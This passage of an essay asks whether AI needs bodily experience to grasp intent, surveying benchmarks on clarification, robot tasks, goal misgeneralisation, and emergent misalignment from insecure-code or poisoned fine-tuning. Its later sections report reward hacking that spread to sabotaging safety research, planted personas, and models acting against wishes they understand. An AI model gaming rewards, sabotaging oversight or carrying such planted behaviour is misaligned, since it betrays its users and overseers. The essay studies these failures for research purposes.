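The third step works like Ryle's regress and Dreyfus's argument about relevance. Like them, it does not count against a trained network, because such a network doesn't consult a list. A current chatbot would have no difficulty with the dice or plastic examples, partly because philosophers have discussed both in print for decades. Whether it can handle cases nobody has thought of yet is a harder question.

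### A bodily background or a shared one

Searle divided the Background into two parts in *Intentionality* (1983). The deep part consists of abilities people have because of their biology, such as walking, eating and grasping. The local part consists of a culture's ways of doing things, such as opening doors and drinking beer from bottles. The hamburger example depends on both, since people eat with their mouths and restaurants serve food ready to eat. The dice example depends almost entirely on the local part, because children are physically able to gamble.

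Searle also held that a person's history with things and other people contributes to the Background only through its effects on the brain. So the body might matter only for what it taught, as with the temporarily paralysed patients, and the question is whether reading is an adequate substitute for bodily experience.

Incao, Mazzola and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap for Embodied and Social Grounding in LLMs*, argue that text is not enough and that a machine needs an active body, a continuous history of experience and a social life shared with others. One of their examples supports step 1 quite directly. Infants who have carried objects themselves look ahead to where another person is taking an object, instead of following the movement. Acting therefore seems to help infants read other people's goals. It may not be the only way to learn this, since Vannuscorps and Caramazza tested people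 born without arms who predicted arm movements as well as other people did.

A shared background also matters because of what speakers assume. Moore points out that people take for granted that whoever they are talking to has leanings like their own, such as wanting to coo over babies. Nobody is entitled to assume this about a chatbot, but the daughter may do so out of habit and leave out what any neighbour would have known. The model then has to infer what she left out, even though it may not share the leanings she assumed.

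### Stories about what other people believe

Many early tests measured whether models could work out what somebody believes. In one kind of story, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate", and a woman who has never seen inside reads the label. To say what she expects to find, a reader has to separate her belief from the facts. Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford, reported in 2023 that OpenAI's models could do this. In the version of his paper published in 2024, GPT-4 solved 75% of 40 such tasks, about as many as six-year-olds do.

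Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, replied within weeks that GPT-3.5 failed when the tests were changed slightly. When he made the bag transparent, it still answered that the woman expected chocolate. In 2024 James Strachan and colleagues gave a wider set of tests to models and 1,907 people. GPT-4 did at least as well as people at recognising hints and irony, but did badly at saying whether someone who had made a tactless remark knew it would hurt. Further tests suggested that GPT-4 could identify which was more likely but did not give a definite answer without proof.

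Later that year, Yuling Gu and colleagues found that models that correctly identified what a person knew often failed to use it when predicting what that person would do. In one of their stories, a shopper carries a tube of crisps to the till, and the crisps inside are mouldy. Models usually said correctly that she didn't know about the mould, but often predicted that she would complain about it instead of paying.

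These disputes concerned models that companies have long since replaced, and answering a question about a character is easier than following an instruction from one. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) tested the second ability. Models followed building instructions from two speakers. The context reliably filled in what one speaker left out, which made that speaker easier to follow. Every model noticed the difference between the speakers, and some were less confident with the unreliable one, but this did not reliably lead them to ask useful questions. Some guessed with high confidence even when asking had little downside, while others questioned the speaker they could have trusted.

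### "Could you pass that from the sofa?"

The HandMeThat benchmark tests how well models interpret ambiguous requests in a simulated household. In one example, a woman who is tidying up puts several books into a box and then says, "Could you pass that from the sofa?" A helper who has watched her should look for a book on the sofa. The model receives everything as text, including the objects and the woman's earlier actions, so it cannot fail because of errors in vision or grasping.

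The tasks have four levels. At the first, the request is clear. At the second, the woman's earlier actions show what she wants. The third also requires the kind of reasoning Grice described. Suppose the room has books in several places, including the sofa, but only one coat, which is also on the sofa, and either a book or the coat would help her. If she wanted the coat, she would have no reason to add "from the sofa", so she probably wants the book there. At the fourth level, the available information doesn't show what she wants, and the helper can only guess based on what people usually want.

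In *Infer Human's Intentions Before Following Natural Language Instructions*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared people, GPT-4 Turbo and small networks trained from scratch on these tasks. Each had one attempt. The table gives the percentage of successes.

| Level | People | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo, told to infer the intention first | Small network trained to infer the intention first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
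| 1. Clear request | 100 | 72 | 80 | 89 |
| 2. Earlier actions settle it | 80 | 16 | 36 | 74 |
| 3. Wording also matters | 40 | 5 | 18 | 52 |
| 4. Nothing settles it | 30 | 9 | 17 | 43 |

GPT-4 Turbo did very badly at the second level, but only partly because it misunderstood what the woman wanted. Wan and colleagues attribute 31% of its failures to that misunderstanding and 36% to planning errors, such as attempting an impossible action. In another 23%, the model handed her something already where it belonged, which might be a misunderstanding or a failure to keep track of the room. It did better when the researchers removed most of the irrelevant objects, which suggests it had trouble picking out what mattered from a long description.

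The small network has about five million adjustable numbers and no general training, yet it came close to people at the second level and beat them at the third and fourth. It was trained on thousands of requests of the same kind and had presumably learned this simulated woman's habits. That is a sort of know-how, gained from training on the task without bodily experience. But the network would be useless in a real flat, and GPT-4 Turbo is now old, so we can't infer much about current assistants from the scores.

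The human scores of 40% and 30% may be the most instructive figures here. The requests were so vague that a human helper would normally ask "Which one?", but the test did not allow that.

### Passing the butter

Tests with robots include what HandMeThat leaves out. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) had language models control a small wheeled robot with a camera and a tray to help deliver butter in a real building. The models could drive, turn, take photographs, consult a map and send messages. Three people who did not know the building or the tasks operated the same robot with the same tools through a web page. Six models attempted each task five times.

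| Task | Main demand | Best model | Average of six models | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Find the packages by the exit | Navigation | 100% | 63% | 100% |
| Pick out the bag likely to hold butter | Reading pictures | 80% | 43% | 100% |
| Notice that the user has moved, and ask where they are | Vision and social sense | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the user confirms taking the butter | Social sense | 20% | 10% | 67% |
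| Plan a long route in short stages | Spatial reasoning | 60% | 20% | 100% |
| Complete the whole delivery | All of these | 40% | 27% | 100% |

Overall, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded 40% of the time, compared with 95% for people. The failures had several causes, and some were problems with navigation rather than with understanding what someone wanted. On the long route, models kept choosing points in a straight line to the target, even though walls were in the way. Claude Opus 4.1 suspected the right bag, but it turned to get a better view, lost its bearings and gave up.

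Waiting for the user is different because it takes almost no skill with space or pictures. Grok 4 announced that the butter had arrived and left for its charging dock six seconds later. People who have carried a tray to someone know that the delivery isn't finished until that person takes what's on it. Step 4 predicts this kind of failure, but a line in the instructions could prevent it, and one of the three people also failed the task. Claude Opus 4.1 got it right once, telling the user that it would leave after they took the butter.

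Extra training on space and objects did not help here. Google's Gemini Robotics ER 1.5 averaged 27%, below Gemini 2.5 Pro, and scored zero on the waiting task. The comparison is rough because Sharrock and colleagues could not tell which version of Gemini the robot model was based on, and its speed suggested a smaller version.

In newer robot tests, the model is mostly told exactly what to do, so the tests measure vision and control. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) gave models instructions such as putting a plate on a stove. When the models moved a simulated arm directly, the most successful, Claude Mythos Preview, completed 5.5% of the tasks. On a subset of ten tasks, its success rate rose from 6% to 32% when it could point a cursor at part of the picture and read what was there and how far away it was. The cursor gave no information about what anyone wanted,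 so the extra successes came from better information about space. When controlling a real robot dog, Claude Opus 4.6 judged that a small bin was safely to the left, then walked the robot into it and dragged the bin along with one of the robot's legs.

Models are much better at programming robots than at steering them. In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) report that Claude Opus 4.7 completed four programming tasks on a robot dog in under ten minutes. The faster of two human teams, helped by an older Claude, had needed about three hours. But Opus 4.7 still could not nudge a beach ball back to the starting point with any precision. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, developers rarely demonstrate that a robot can handle new objects, places and tasks, and most demonstrations use robots tuned for one task in one setting.

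A robot's failure in an unfamiliar kitchen is therefore weak evidence that the language model directing it misunderstood a request. Most of these failures would not affect the assistant in the mother's flat, because a handyman does the lifting there. People should worry more that none of the six models asked where the missing user had gone.

### When a question is worth its cost

Whether to ask depends on how likely the assistant is to be wrong and on how much a mistake would cost. Suppose the assistant is about to have the bookcase moved out of the living room. It has read the daughter's message as permission to do this. If that reading is wrong, the mother may reach for a handhold that has gone, and we can put the cost at 100. Asking first costs 5, for the daughter's time and patience. If *p* is the chance that the reading is right, then:

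- acting at once has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × 100
- asking has a loss of 5, assuming that the answer settles the matter.

Acting is better than asking only if *p* is above 95%. If the assistant rates its reading 98% likely to be right, its expected loss from acting is 2, less than the 5 it would lose by asking, so it acts. But if the readings it rates at 98% are right only 80% of the time, the true expected loss from acting is 20, and it should have asked.

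Suppose an assistant loses 5 points for asking a question and 100 for acting on a misreading. If it reads requests in unfamiliar situations correctly 80% of the time and knows this, it will ask and lose 5. A second assistant that is right 90% of the time but believes it is right 98% of the time will act without asking and lose 10 on average. The second assistant understands people better but loses twice as much because it overestimates its accuracy. When someone can easily answer a question, an assistant does more harm by failing to notice that it doesn't know what a person wants than by not knowing.

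The daughter's answer may be less helpful if she doesn't know which piece of furniture her mother holds on to. If a 10% chance of a mistake remains after she replies, the expected loss from asking is 5 + 10 = 15, which is still less than the 20 from not asking. If a 16% chance remains, the expected loss is 21, and asking is no longer worthwhile. Forty questions about one flat would add up to a loss of 200, so an assistant that asks about every lamp and cushion is not being usefully careful.

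*CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) uses a similar calculation to decide whether a robot should carry out an instruction, ask about it or refuse. It assigns a penalty of 20 to carrying out an unsafe instruction and 1 to asking about a harmless one. If every instruction is either harmless or unsafe, the robot should carry one out only when the chance that it is harmless exceeds 18/19, or about 95%.

The calculation needs an accurate estimate of *p*, which is hard to get from a model. A natural method is to ask a model the same question ten times and see how often the answers agree. Derner tried this on household instructions with three small current models, each with and without a short reasoning step. Depending on the model and setting, all ten answers agreed for 74% to 98% of the instructions. Agreement therefore does little to show whether the model is 98% or 80% reliable in a given case, since the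 answers would agree about as often in both.

Telling a model the penalties for mistakes helped, but not enough. On household instructions, the average loss was 0.83 when the models simply chose an action and 0.57 when the prompt listed the penalties. It fell to 0.28 when a separate program combined the ten answers with the model's ratings of how ambiguous, impossible or risky each instruction was. Derner had fitted that program to 432 instructions with known right answers. In the tests, the program carried out none of the 142 unsafe instructions, but it carried out only 72% of the clear ones, compared with 92% for the models on their own. In two unfamiliar robot settings, its advantage over the prompt that listed the penalties was statistically significant for only two of the six combinations of model and setting.

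### Whether models ask when they should

Without further guidance, models usually guess what someone wants. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) showed six models photographs of indoor scenes with 6,069 instructions that a robot should not simply carry out. Some were impossible, and others were unclear, such as a request to move "the wooden block" when there were several. Gemini 2.5 Flash held back most often, in 39% of cases. On average, the models held back 41% of the time when the object was missing from the scene, but only 2.6% of the time when several objects fitted the description. When asked for a favourite or the ugliest item, GPT-5.4 sometimes chose one, even though the picture didn't show what the person liked.

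More reasoning made GPT-5.4 hold back less often, perhaps because it found more ways to make a plan work. Instructions had a much larger effect. When the researchers gave two of the models a paragraph explaining that holding back was acceptable and when to do it, one model's rate of holding back rose from 15% to 88% and the other's from 18% to 91%. As with the car-wash question, a better prompt helped without adding any experience, so a lack of experience cannot explain most of the guessing.

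An important weakness of the test is that every instruction called for holding back, so a model that questioned every instruction would have scored 100%. Guessing might also be reasonable in some cases, since a person who asks for "the wooden block" may not care which one.

Other results confirm that models can ask too little or too much. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes five cases in which an instruction contained an ambiguous verb, such as "finalize", which could mean saving a document or sending it. No model pointed out the ambiguity, although some happened to choose the safer reading. A Claude Opus model that had acted too readily in one case asked for a customer's account number in another, when it needed only the order number. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that telling models to ask made them either question every request or ask questions too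 vague to be useful.

Even when models ask for clarification more often, they may not ask on the questions they would otherwise get wrong. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) compared complete questions with versions that left out necessary details. On the incomplete questions, models asked for clarification or declined to answer about a third of the time. The share of correct answers fell from 59.9% to 31.8%, but the share of wrong answers fell only from 38.5% to 34.5%. About half of the answers the models did give to incomplete questions were wrong.

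*Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) included tasks in a simulated laboratory, where the agent had to put an object in a particular box depending on a result. The researchers removed the rule that linked results to boxes but let the agent ask for it. In the failures they inspected, the agent chose a box without asking. The missing information was a rule that anyone could have stated in a sentence, so knowing more about bodies would not have helped.

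*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) offers the explanation that developers mainly train models to answer questions and seldom to judge when a question needs clarifying. If so, they can train for that too. Li and colleagues use reinforcement learning with two rewards. The first increases with how much the user's reply raises the probability of the right answer, so it favours informative questions. The second depends on whether the request was ambiguous, so it favours asking when clarification is needed. *CLEAT* (2026), which trains a model with a similar aim, reports that the model asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions and judged correctly whether to ask in about 84% of all cases.

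These results weaken step 4 as a claim about what text-trained models must do. The models often misjudge intent, but prompts and training that involve no body reduce the mistakes considerably. A defender of step 4 can still say that the tests overstate the models' ability, because a researcher has removed a detail or put two blocks on a table, and the missing information is easy to notice once a model looks for it. In the daughter's case, nothing in her message or photographs indicates that her mother sleeps on the sofa, but a nurse might wonder about it because she has known patients who could not lie flat.

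An AI can find such gaps without foreseeing them. Bekris, Glytsos and colleagues (2026) observe in *CLARA* that models tend to overestimate how well they understand broad requests such as "clean the room". Their system asks about the user's preferences, then gives the user a picture of the finished room to check. In their experiments and user studies, this produced more accurate results than a leading alternative. A picture also lets the user object to things that nobody thought to ask about. If the mother saw her living room with a high, firm armchair in place of the sofa, she would probably object that she had nowhere to sleep.

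## How learned values extend to new cases, and why they go wrong

The mother can look at a picture of the finished room and object before anyone moves her sofa, but nobody can check every decision this way. The other decisions depend on which values the assistant learned in training and how those values extend to her flat. Step 5 of the argument is that the recorded failures of value generalisation come from a lack of bodily know-how. Researchers caused many of these failures deliberately, by controlling what a system learned from, so there is good evidence about why they happened.

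### Two goals with the same training score

Suppose a developer trains the assistant on homes people have prepared for patients leaving hospital, and reviewers score its suggestions without error. The assistant might learn to remove hazards, or it might learn to serve what the patient values, which includes not falling.

| Case | If the goal is to remove hazards | If the goal is to serve what the patient values |
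| --- | --- | --- |
| Training: loose rug by the bed | Take it up | Take it up |
| Training: cable across the hall | Tape it down | Tape it down |
| Training: dark passage to the bathroom | Add a night light | Add a night light |
| New: wobbly bookcase full of her late husband's records | Take it away | Fix it to the wall |

The training score is a sum over the training cases. If a system *f* gives the answer *f*(*x*) in case *x*, and *s* is the reviewers' scoring rule, then

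*S*(*f*) = *s*(*x*₁, *f*(*x*₁)) + *s*(*x*₂, *f*(*x*₂)) + … + *s*(*x*ₙ, *f*(*x*ₙ)).

If another system *g* gives the same answers as *f* in all *n* training cases, every term is the same for both, so *S*(*f*) = *S*(*g*). This is true for any scoring rule, so more careful reviewers would not help. Only a case like the bookcase can distinguish between the two goals.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) explain in *Goal Misgeneralization* that when several solutions score equally well in training, the system's *inductive biases* affect which one it learns. These are tendencies towards some solutions over others that come from the network's design and training procedure. Chance also affects the outcome, for instance through the random numbers the network starts with. The Dreyfus brothers made an earlier version of this point when they argued that any set of examples fits many generalisations.

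Shah and colleagues reserve the term goal misgeneralisation for a narrower class of failures. The system must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation, but its behaviour must fit some other goal instead. They count a system as capable if a little extra training or a better prompt would make it do the task well. A failure that comes purely from missing know-how, such as an assistant being unable to recognise a handhold under any prompt, is therefore not goal misgeneralisation. A defender of step 5 can still argue that having a body changes a learner's inductive biases and so affects which goal it picks up.

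### Running past the coin

The best-known demonstration uses a simple video game called CoinRun. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to get past enemies and obstacles and reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. The agent started at the left of each level, and during training the coin was always at the right-hand end.

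The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Its reward had been correct throughout, since it had scored points only for reaching the coin. But the agent had learned to go right, because that had earned the same score during training as going for the coin.

The researchers tested this description of the agent's goal by letting it pass through the wall at the end of the level. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time. Another part of the system, which estimates how many points are still to come, gave its highest estimates just before the wall. The two parts had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin from the same experience.

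Moving the coin in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. The pressure to learn the right goal must have been slight, because an agent that ignores the coin often runs into it anyway. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up study, a baseline agent got the moved coin in 55.5% of levels and the standard trained agent in 59.1%. If an agent that ignores the coin and goes right misses about 45% of moved coins, and the coin is moved in 2% of levels, the agent loses the reward in only about 0.9% of all levels.

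The follow-up also tried a second remedy, another training method that, like the first, did not give the agent a body. The resulting agent kept learning in the new levels without receiving any information about rewards there, and it turned back for coins that the standard agent left behind.

The CoinRun agent learned by trial and error, but still did not acquire the intended goal. A follower of Dreyfus could object that the agent has no needs, and that a programmed reward is a poor substitute for hunger. But Langosco and colleagues compare the agent with humans, who do have such needs. Evolution favoured people who left many descendants, yet people mostly care about other things, such as food and love. Bodily needs give a creature its own goals, which may differ from what evolution selected for.

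Sometimes the right generalisation is unclear. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. This was a mistake only if the designers cared about shape rather than colour, and a person who had seen only yellow lines would also have to ask them which mattered.

An agent can also learn the wrong value even when its training includes evidence of the right one. In a game that Shah and colleagues designed, the agent earns points for apples and loses them when monsters catch it. Shields protect it but earn no points. An agent trained on games of 25 steps, in which monsters were nearly always present, kept collecting shields in longer games after the monsters were gone. In training it had earned points for apples and never for shields, but preferring shields had worked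 well enough. Agents trained on games of 100 steps did not have this problem.

### What forty consistent choices leave open

Language models make similar mistakes with examples in a prompt. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a large DeepMind model of the time, ten worked examples in which it asked a user for the values of two unknown letters and then did a sum. When they asked it for 6 + 2, it asked what 6 was. Its instructions were to give the answer once it knew all the values, but every example had included a question, so Gopher treated asking a question as part of the task.

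Now suppose the daughter has approved ten changes to the flat, each of which was cheap and protected her mother's independence. For the eleventh, the assistant has to predict whether she will prefer a cheap change that takes away some independence or an expensive one that protects it. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) is a test built from choices of this kind. It pairs a value, such as avoiding harm or keeping promises, with a surface preference, such as formal language. In every example, an imaginary user chooses the option that has both. The test question then offers one option with the value and another with the surface preference.

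A model that always followed the deeper value would score 1, and guessing would score 0.5. The nine models tested, all from 2025 or earlier, averaged 0.30. The best, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 0.40. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones from the same family. Telling the models to follow the deeper value raised the average only to 0.33. Asking them to reason first lowered it to 0.25, apparently because their reasoning often focused on the surface features.

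These scores look terrible, but the examples give no reason to prefer the value. This follows from Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change the odds between two hypotheses:

*P*(value | choices) / *P*(surface | choices) = [*P*(choices | value) / *P*(choices | surface)] × [*P*(value) / *P*(surface)].

Here "value" is the hypothesis that the user was choosing by the value, and "surface" is the hypothesis that the user was choosing by the surface preference. Both predict every choice equally well, so the ratio in the first square brackets is 1 and the examples leave the odds unchanged. Seeing more such choices doesn't help a model tell which hypothesis is true. The results fit this, as the average score was 0.31 with the fewest examples and 0.30 with 20 or 40. The benchmark therefore measures which hypothesis models tend to adopt when the examples fit both, which is usually the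 surface one.

Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that it is not always reasonable to predict that a user will choose the option that fits their preferred value. They also had people check the material. When told which value a user preferred, these people predicted the user's choice correctly in 91% of cases. This was easier than the models' task because they did not have to work out the value from a series of choices, so the figure is little evidence of how people would do on that task. Models were also very accurate when the researchers told them which value each option expressed, but they were weak at recognizing which value lay behind the choices.

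That is a serious weakness in an assistant learning what a family cares about. But it appeared with contrasts such as formal and informal language, where experience of sore joints and bad falls is irrelevant. A lack of bodily experience would also not easily explain why telling a model the name of the value helped so much.

### Insecure code, with and without a reason

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found the opposite failure, in which training on one narrow task changed a model's behaviour far beyond that task. They further trained GPT-4o on requests for code, paired with answers that contained security flaws. The users had not asked for the flaws, and the answers didn't mention them. Afterwards, the model sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*.

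Betley and colleagues also trained two comparison models. One learned from secure answers to the same requests. The other learned from the same insecure answers, but the users now asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither became broadly misaligned. They suggested that the stated purpose mattered because it explained the insecure answers without implying that the assistant was malicious.

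Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) later repeated the training with the classroom request in *Conditional misalignment* and found almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But when they reworded the questions to resemble the training requests, for instance by mentioning materials for a class, a GPT-4.1 model gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, compared with only 0.3% for GPT-4o.

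Mixing bad examples with good ones can hide the problem in the same way. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. They also trained on mixtures of insecure code, up to 90% of the examples, and ordinary helpful conversation. Fewer than 0.4% of answers to ordinary questions were misaligned, but the rate reached 25% when the prompt asked for answers formatted as code.

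A developer who tested the assistant on ordinary questions would see nothing wrong. If the bad examples in its training were about cancelled orders, for instance, the daughter might be the first to discover the problem, when she asked it to return a grab rail.

### Permission to cheat

Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task that the score was meant to measure. For example, a model might write a program that passes the one test provided but fails on every other input. Anthropic's *persona selection model* reports that training Claude to cheat on coding tasks also made it broadly misaligned, to the point of sabotaging safety research. The company's explanation is that the model not only learns to write bad code but also infers from the cheating what sort of character the assistant is.

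*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers a theory of how learned values extend to new cases. According to the theory, a model learns to simulate many kinds of characters during pretraining, because human writing is full of them. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the assistant. Training on an example of cheating makes characters who would cheat more likely, and those characters may have other bad habits.

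This suggests a counterintuitive remedy, which is to tell the model during training that cheating is allowed. Late in 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that this method, called inoculation prompting, substantially reduced the spread of misalignment, as Dubiński and colleagues recount. Once it was allowed, cheating was no longer a sign of bad character in the assistant, just as bluffing at poker does not earn a player a reputation for lying. A separate paper, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), used instructions that explicitly asked for this kind of cheating, such as code that passes the one test and nothing else.

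Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) also tested the method on harmless habits, in a different paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained GPT-4.1 on Spanish answers written in capital letters. When the training examples included an instruction to always speak Spanish, the model later answered in English, often in capitals. When the training examples contained insecure code, adding the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment once the instruction was removed. An instruction that described the flaws in the code also did this, but a similarly worded one that did not mention the flaws had no such effect, so the effect depended on what the instruction meant.

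Tan and colleagues also have a more mechanical explanation, based on surprise. For each token in the training text, training raises the network's score for that token in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the network already gave it. If the network gives a flawed line of code a probability of 1%, this factor is 0.99. If an instruction raises that probability to 60%, the factor is only 0.40, so the model changes less in general. The two explanations are compatible, because an instruction can make flawed code less surprising only if the network has learned what the instruction implies.

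The classroom request and the inoculation results suggest that models respond to the intent they infer from their training, in the limited sense that they learn different things from the same answers depending on the apparent reason for them. Another experiment supports this. Researchers trained GPT-4.1 on thousands of ordinary examples and 90 answers to personal questions that matched the life of Adolf Hitler, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. When asked its name in the same format as those 90, the model answered Hitler 31% of the time, even though a favourite composer is weak evidence of who someone is.

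But models also read intent crudely. Tan and colleagues found that training on odd tastes in art and music, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, also caused some emergent misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues tried to prevent the Hitler persona by adding an instruction during training to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Without the instruction, the persona nearly disappeared in most of the trained models, but it often came back when they were told *never* to adopt unexpected characters. A person who understood that instruction would have avoided the persona. The models seem to have connected the persona with the topic of unexpected characters as much as with being asked to play one.

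These failures are poor evidence for step 5. After training on insecure code, the models generalized from small clues to sweeping conclusions about character, as people do. Stories and gossip contain many examples of this. If the models had lacked any sense of why people do things, the insecure code would probably have taught them only to write more of it.

### Predicting which values move together

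Values can also extend badly to new cases even when the training examples are good. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) cite earlier research in which training models to be more empathetic made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories or give problematic advice. An assistant trained to be warm might therefore agree too readily when the daughter says the soft sofa will be fine.

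In October 2026, Liu and colleagues reported a systematic attempt to predict such effects. They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution and trained four open models, with between 7 and 32 billion adjustable numbers, on one value at a time. They then gave the models dilemmas in which two values recommended different actions. If *a* is the share of dilemmas in which a model sided with a given value before training and *a*′ the share afterwards, the effect is

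- (*a*′ − *a*) / (1 − *a*) if the share rose or stayed the same
- (*a*′ − *a*) / *a* if it fell.

For instance, if training on honesty raises a model's support for privacy from 60% to 70%, the effect is 0.10 / 0.40 = 0.25, a quarter of the possible improvement. If support falls to 45%, the effect is −0.25.

The researchers then tried to predict these effects from how similar two values are. Similarity between the values' written descriptions predicted almost nothing (correlation 0.05). A measure based on the network's internal activity did much better (correlation 0.45). For each value, the researchers compared the activity for answers that followed it with the activity for answers that went against it. Pairs of values that produced similar differences tended to move together in training. Any symmetrical measure of similarity could have reached a correlation of at most about 0.89, so the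 activity measure leaves much unexplained.

The result partly resembles Ryle's distinction. What a value amounts to in a model depends on how the model applies it to cases, which a definition barely captures. But the models learned from text to apply values and showed this in text, so applying a value, as opposed to stating it, does not necessarily require a body. The study also suggests a limit to what a constitution can achieve by its wording alone, since training may strengthen or weaken two principles together even when they look unrelated.

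### Three explanations of one mistake

Suppose that the assistant has the bookcase taken away, and the mother falls because she has nothing to hold. It may not have grasped what it is like to stand up on a weak hip. It may have learned to remove hazards because nothing in its training told that goal apart from the intended one. Or it may have known exactly what she would want and done something else, because its training had rewarded something else. These explanations make different predictions:

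| Explanation | Where mistakes should be most common | What should reduce them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing bodily understanding | Requests that depend on how bodies move and feel | Bodily experience, or far better records of it |
| Ambiguous training data | Cases where goals that agreed in training come apart | Training cases that separate the goals |
| Understanding without motivation | Cases where the person's wishes conflict with what training rewarded | Different rewards, since further explanation would change little |

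The experiments mostly fit the second row. Moving a few coins, playing longer games and stating a reason for insecure code all changed what a system learned, and none of these changes involved a body. But researchers chose coins and code because they are easy to control, not because they expected a lack of bodily experience to cause mistakes there. The results therefore show that ambiguity is enough to cause such failures, and leave open whether a lack of bodily experience causes others.

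### Knowing what people want and aiming at it

The third explanation has a long history among people who worry about very powerful AI. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a machine called the Outcome Pump, which resets time until events match the user's description. The user's elderly mother is trapped in a burning building. If he asks only for her to be far from the building, a neighbour would understand that he wants her alive, but an explosion that throws her body clear would satisfy the machine's criteria. Adding a button to cancel bad outcomes does not help, because a falling beam can kill the user before he presses it.

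An obvious reply is that a really intelligent machine would understand what the user meant. Rob Bensinger answered it in a 2013 essay called "The genie knows, but doesn't care". His argument can be put like this:

1. A sufficiently intelligent AI could work out what its designers meant.
2. This would affect what it does only if it already had the goal of doing what they meant.
3. Its designers have to give it that goal before it becomes too powerful to correct.
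4. At that stage, they can't rely on the powerful AI's understanding to tell them how to build the goal in.
5. So the fact that an AI will one day understand people does not make it safe.

*Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, from earlier in this dispute, gives the example of an AI that has the goal of making people happy and puts everybody on a drug drip. It listens to their protests and understands that its programmers now regard the goal as a mistake, but it carries on because nobody gave it the goal of doing what they wanted.

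In October 2023, Matthew Barnett challenged part of this picture in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. GPT-4 was nowhere near superintelligent, yet it seemed to follow people's directions and act within moral limits fairly well. Barnett inferred that a usable specification of human values was easier to obtain than writers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), such as Yudkowsky and Bensinger, had suggested. He stressed that he was not claiming they had expected AIs to fail to understand human values. He also accepted that a system can know what people value without caring about it.

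Some critics replied that MIRI had always expected AIs to understand people, but Barnett had already said he wasn't claiming otherwise. A better reply was that an approximate specification of human values may be good enough for a chatbot but dangerous as the goal of a much more powerful system, which would search harder for outcomes that score well, including ones nobody wants. Others largely agreed with Barnett. They had once thought nobody could safely extract human values in a usable form before superintelligence arrived, but language models had changed their minds.

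Barnett's point weakens the fourth premise. Bensinger's argument fits a machine whose programmers write its goal before it gains understanding. A language model gains much of its understanding in pretraining, before post-training shapes its goals, so developers can try to direct it towards something it already represents, such as what a patient would want. But Barnett's point doesn't affect the second premise, and the same problem can occur here as with the coin. Reviewers' approval and the mother's wishes may coincide in every training case, so a model that understands both could learn to aim at either.

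This dispute raises a problem for step 5, regardless of who, if anyone, was right. A model that can say what the mother wants and then acts against it does not lack understanding, bodily or otherwise. Several incidents in 2026, in which models broke rules they could state, appear to be examples of this.

### Values absorbed along with knowledge

Behind Bensinger's argument is the *orthogonality thesis*, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defended. It holds that an agent of any level of intelligence could have almost any goal. In Bostrom's example, a superintelligent machine with the sole aim of making paperclips turns everything into paperclips, including people. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that the thesis does not apply to language models. The reasoning, published in August 2026, runs roughly as follows:

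1. An agent in the real world faces the frame problem, because it cannot examine every possibility. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, for example, there are 10,000⁵⁰⁰, or 10²⁰⁰⁰, possible replies of 500 words.
2. In living things, values do much of the work of picking out what is relevant.
3. Language models do it by learning which continuations of a text are plausible.
4. What is plausible in human writing depends on the writers' values as well as on their knowledge.
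5. So a model that learns what is relevant from human writing absorbs human values along with the knowledge.

Therefore, a model asked to design a paperclip factory would not propose using people as raw material, because hardly anyone who writes about factories would. This explains fairly well why a chatbot doesn't seal a hamburger in plastic or empty the mother's flat of furniture. It also counts against step 3, since it implies that text conveys both facts about bodies and a sense of what matters to people who have them.

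However, Heylighen goes too far in giving such a proposal a probability of zero. Writing contains villains as well as decent people, and training GPT-4o on a modest amount of insecure code was enough to make it give villainous answers. Models may also pick up knowledge and values together in pretraining, but later training can change one without changing the other much. The GPT-4o model trained on poisonous fish recipes gave misaligned answers to questions about the sea, but did as well as the original on a standard test of truthfulness.

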